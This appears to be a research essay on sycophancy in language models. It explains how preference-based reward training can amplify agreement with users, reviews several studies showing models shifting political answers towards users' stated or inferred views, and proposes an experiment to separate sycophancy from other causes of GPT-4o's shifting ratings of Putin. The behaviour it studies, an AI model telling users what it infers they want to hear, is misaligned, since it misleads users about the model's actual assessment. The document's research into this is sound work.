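Companies train chat models partly on people's choices between pairs of replies, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. A second model learns to predict those choices and gives each reply a score, or reward. The company trains the chat model to produce replies that score highly. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) note in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. Agreement can therefore earn a higher reward.

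Even a mild preference can have a large effect. Suppose people choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time when two replies are otherwise equally good. In the usual formula, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. In the idealised version of this training, the odds that the model gives the agreeing reply are then multiplied by

exp(0.41 / β)

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is 0.2, the odds rise almost eightfold, and a model that used to agree half the time now agrees about 88% of the time.

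The best-known early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, found that AI assistants adapted free-form answers to users' stated views. The models in that study are several generations old, but newer ones still adapt their answers to users' stated political views.

### What the safeguards can rule out

The Putin study guarded against sycophancy by giving GPT-4o a research purpose for the essay, calling the rating an "unrelated task", and asking for the model's "true perceptions".

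The request gave a research purpose, and a team collecting essays on both sides could run short of favourable ones whatever its members think of Putin. If GPT-4o believed this explanation, it should have learned almost nothing about their opinions from the request.

But a research purpose doesn't make the person asking seem neutral. Törnberg and Schimmel put political survey questions to six models, including GPT-4o, and asked them to describe who was probably asking. 94% of the replies described a researcher, pollster or academic, although the prompt didn't identify the person. On 30 highly partisan questions, the models also identified the typical Democratic answer as the one this person wanted 75% of the time. Models may similarly assume that a researcher disapproves of Putin. But this would lower the ratings after every kind of essay, so it could not explain why they differ between essays.

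Telling GPT-4o that the rating is an unrelated task might stop it from continuing to argue the essay's side. It does less to prevent sycophancy, because the same person is still asking. If GPT-4o had inferred from the essay request that the user admired Putin, changing the subject would give it no reason to drop that inference.

Asking for true perceptions tells the model that the user wants its own judgement. Törnberg and Schimmel made a similar request in all their partisan prompts, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The models' answers still moved a long way towards the user's politics. Lehr and colleagues went further by also telling GPT-4o to rely on its broad knowledge and not on the earlier task. In the pilots, that instruction roughly halved the essay effect, but it could have done so by reducing sycophancy, the influence of the essay's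 content, or both.

The instruction does make one form of demand effect less likely. The experimenters had, in effect, asked GPT-4o to give the same rating whichever essay it had written. GPT-4o could have produced the essay effect by cooperating with them only if it disregarded that instruction and acted on a hypothesis they had not mentioned.

Sycophancy also doesn't easily explain why the model's rating shifted more when it was offered a choice than when it was ordered to write the essay. A blunt order to praise Putin should be stronger evidence that the user admires him than an offer of choice that comes with a practical reason for wanting praise. Sycophancy could still account for part of the shift in both conditions.

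### How models respond to a user's politics

In an April 2026 experiment, Törnberg and Schimmel measured whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans on the 500 survey questions where the two groups differed most. With no introduction, the answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70% to 77% of questions, depending on the model. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to 14% to 43%. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to 85% to 93%. Describing the user as a university researcher changed the share by no more than five percentage points.

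The models may have treated "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes, but argue that it isn't the main cause, partly because the models that leaned furthest left at first also moved furthest right (*r* = 0.80). That correlation is weak evidence because there were only six models, and if all six ended up in the same place, those that started furthest left would have moved furthest anyway. The models' reports of what the user wants to hear fit sycophancy better, although a model's account of its answers may not describe how it produced them.

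GPT-4o's answers shifted less than the other models' on the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements. On a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right), its average went from −1.12 to −0.50, and it was the only model that stayed left of centre for the conservative user. That shift equals about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, while the gap for Putin's leadership in Study 1 was 1.5 points. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4o's answers about Putin might shift more easily than its average answer to a political questionnaire. But asking for an essay reveals much less about a user than stating a party and ideology does, so sycophancy would have to be unusually strong to produce the whole essay effect.

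Newer models also adapt to users. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave models short biographies of invented users who varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education, then asked questions from national election surveys. On a five-point scale, answers to liberal and conservative users differed by an average of 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. These gaps equal about 0.9, 1.0 and 2.2 points on a seven-point scale. The other biographical details had little effect.

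A user can also reveal a political view without stating it. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues replaced one side's terms in a debate with the other side's, such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants", the models' answers moved towards the side whose terms the question used. The average difference across ten models was 0.74 points on the five-point scale. Changing the assumptions built into a question made a difference of 1.14 points. It is unclear whether the models were responding to the words themselves or to the kind of person who uses them, and the same is true of a request for a "pro-Putin" essay.

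In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of a user's identity and opinions. They had 13 models comment on short news items about policy. Some prompts described the user's political group, some included a first-person argument for one side, and some did both. Three models, two of them among the 13, scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The table shows how much further right the comments were when the added information was right-wing than when it was left-wing.

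| Model | User's political group | User's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi K2.5 adapted strongly to the user's group but moved away from the side the user argued for. Across all 13 models, those that responded more to the user's group tended to respond less to the user's argument (Spearman's ρ = −0.76), so a model can seem resistant to sycophancy in one test and highly sycophantic in another.

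When the user argued a case, the argument might have changed the model's response regardless of who made it. The shifts towards the user's group are better evidence of accommodation, because those prompts contained no argument about the news item. But they described the model as "providing an analysis for a user whose background is provided below", which could be read as an invitation to tailor the comment.

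The two influences sometimes conflicted. When a user from a group called Committed Conservatives argued for a left-wing position, comments from Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved 6.9 and 6.8 points to the right, respectively. The shift matched the group's politics rather than the user's argument. Fu and colleagues advise caution about the exact figures because the three scoring models agreed less often when a prompt included both kinds of information.

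Longer conversations give a model more of the user's arguments to respond to. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, had another model play the user in five-turn conversations in Portuguese with 13 assistants. The 38 topics included the Brazilian presidents Lula and Bolsonaro. When the user kept asking for the assistant's opinion, the median assistant sided with whichever position the user held on 50% of topics. When the user debated the topic without asking for an opinion, it did so on 79%. Both kinds of conversation could include arguments, so the increase cannot be attributed to sycophancy alone.

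### What *Confirming Our Biases?* measured

*Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of prompt across six models. Every prompt began with a belief, such as "I personally believe that abortion is totally justified", and ended with a yes-or-no question about it. In the *explicit* prompts, the user also asked the model to focus on reasons and evidence that either supported or challenged the belief. The *implicit* prompts left out this request.

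The study covered ten topics, including abortion, the French Revolution and three matters of fact, such as whether gravity makes objects fall. It involved no essays or ratings of leaders. For each belief, the researchers also used its opposite, and for each implicit question they used both phrasings. A model with fixed opinions would therefore agree with the user half the time and give the answer that fitted an explicit request half the time. The percentages in each cell of the table don't always add up to 100 because models sometimes avoided answering yes or no.

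| Model | Explicit: followed / went against the request | Implicit: agreed / disagreed with the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.6 / 14.0 | 50.3 / 42.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 80.6 / 17.5 | 54.3 / 43.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.0 / 25.0 | 56.5 / 43.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5 / 27.5 | 47.3 / 52.8 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 / 32.5 | 51.0 / 49.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.6 / 39.7 | 51.5 / 48.3 |

The explicit request had a clear effect on every model. Stating a belief alone had little effect, and the rate of agreement was significantly above one half only for Qwen 2.5 and GPT-5 Nano. (The paper's discussion also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its table gives *p* = .211 for that model.) Adas and colleagues included evasive answers in the total, which hides a similar tendency in Gemini 3 Pro. When Gemini answered yes or no, it agreed with the user 54% of the time, close to GPT-5 Nano's 56%. In models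 with adjustable reasoning, more reasoning made no systematic difference.

These small effects seem to conflict with Törnberg and Schimmel's large ones. Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap. Differences between the questions probably matter more. A yes-or-no answer shows a change only if the model switches sides, which few models will do on a question about gravity. A model may also be able to infer more about the answers a user would like from a party label than from a single belief.

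Llama 3.3 70B was the model most responsive to the user's argument in Fu and colleagues' study, but it did not tend to agree with the beliefs stated without reasons in *Confirming Our Biases?*. Although the two studies differ in other ways, this suggests that the reasons a user gives can matter more to a model than the fact that the user holds the view, and a persuasive essay also contains reasons.

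The explicit prompts are the closest to the Putin experiment. In some of them, the user stated a belief and then asked for evidence against it, much as a critic of a leader might ask for an essay praising him. The request evidently affected Gemini's answers more than the stated belief did. Its answers matched the request 83.6% of the time overall. Even if they matched every time the user asked for support, they must also have matched in at least 67% of the cases where the user asked for evidence against their own belief.

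The prompts also asked for a yes or no before the explanation. Three of the models, Apertus, Llama and Qwen, had no adjustable reasoning setting and presumably answered before writing any arguments. They still followed the request 67.5% to 75% of the time, so a request for one side's case can change a model's verdict before it has made that case. Unlike these users, however, Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o to set the essay aside before rating Putin.

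### An experiment to separate the explanations

In the Putin study, the user never gave an opinion of Putin, so the request was the only clue to it. A better experiment would have the user state an opinion and then vary it independently of the essay. It would vary three things:

- whether the essay is favourable or unfavourable
- whether the model or another writer produced it
- whether the user says that he admires or dislikes the leader

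This gives eight conditions. In half of them, the user asks the model for the essay. In the other half, he says that he asked a colleague for it and pastes it in. The pasted essays should be ones the model wrote in the first half, so that the content is identical. Every user should give the same ordinary reason for needing the essay, such as coaching a debating team, and should not mention research, so that the model is less likely to recognise an experiment.

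For each kind of user, the experiment also needs a comparison in which the user states his opinion and then asks for an essay on an unrelated subject. This measures the effect of the stated opinion alone, which could be zero or even negative, as it was for Kimi K2.5 with arguments.

A favourable essay for a user who admires the leader would not show whether sycophancy or the essay raised the rating, because both would push it up. Fu and colleagues also found that when a prompt gave both the user's group and an argument, the combined shift was smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. Once one influence has moved the rating, the other may therefore add little.

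The explanations predict different ratings when a user says he dislikes the leader but asks for a favourable essay. The table shows each prediction relative to the model's rating of the leader after it writes an unrelated essay for the same user. In the last column, the user asks for the favourable essay, but the model rates the leader without writing it.

| Explanation | Model wrote the essay | Another writer wrote it | Requested but not written |
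|---|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the user's stated opinion | No rise | No rise | No rise |
| Model follows the direction of the request | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| Essay's content moves the rating | Rise | Equal rise | No rise |
| Model stays consistent with its own essay | Rise | No rise | No rise |

If the essay effect in the Putin study came from the model agreeing with the user, it should disappear here, because the user has said that he dislikes the leader. If the model's rating still rises, agreement can't be the whole cause, but the result would not show which of the other explanations is right.

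The control in the last column tests the effect of the request without the essay. The user could ask for a favourable essay, then cancel the request in the same message and ask for a rating instead. The request stays in the context window, but the model has neither written an essay nor agreed to write one. If the rating still rose, that would mean asking for praise is enough to change it. The control works best with a model that doesn't reason before replying, since a reasoning model might draft the arguments anyway.

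The explanations can also all be true. Suppose the rating for this user is 3.5 after an unrelated essay, 3.7 when he cancels the request, 4.1 after another writer's essay and 4.3 after the model's own. The request then accounts for 0.2 points of the 0.8-point rise, the content for 0.4 and the model's authorship for 0.2. If ratings vary as much as they did in Study 1, an experiment would need about 75 conversations per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference between two conditions.

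The statement "I dislike this leader" might lower the rating because it is negative text, regardless of who holds the opinion. To test this, the user could attribute the same opinion to a neighbour in some conversations and give none of his own. If the neighbour's dislike lowers the rating as much as the user's does, the model is responding to the words and not accommodating the user. GPT-4o adopted planted answers to moral dilemmas far more often when Wang and Koch attributed them to the user than to another AI, so it would probably treat the user's and the neighbour's opinions differently.

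The experimenters could also use Törnberg and Schimmel's check and ask the model, in a separate branch of each conversation, what rating the user would like to hear. If the model gives the same answer after a request for praise as after a request for criticism, it probably isn't inferring the user's opinion from the request. Researchers could apply this check to the original Putin prompts without running the full experiment.
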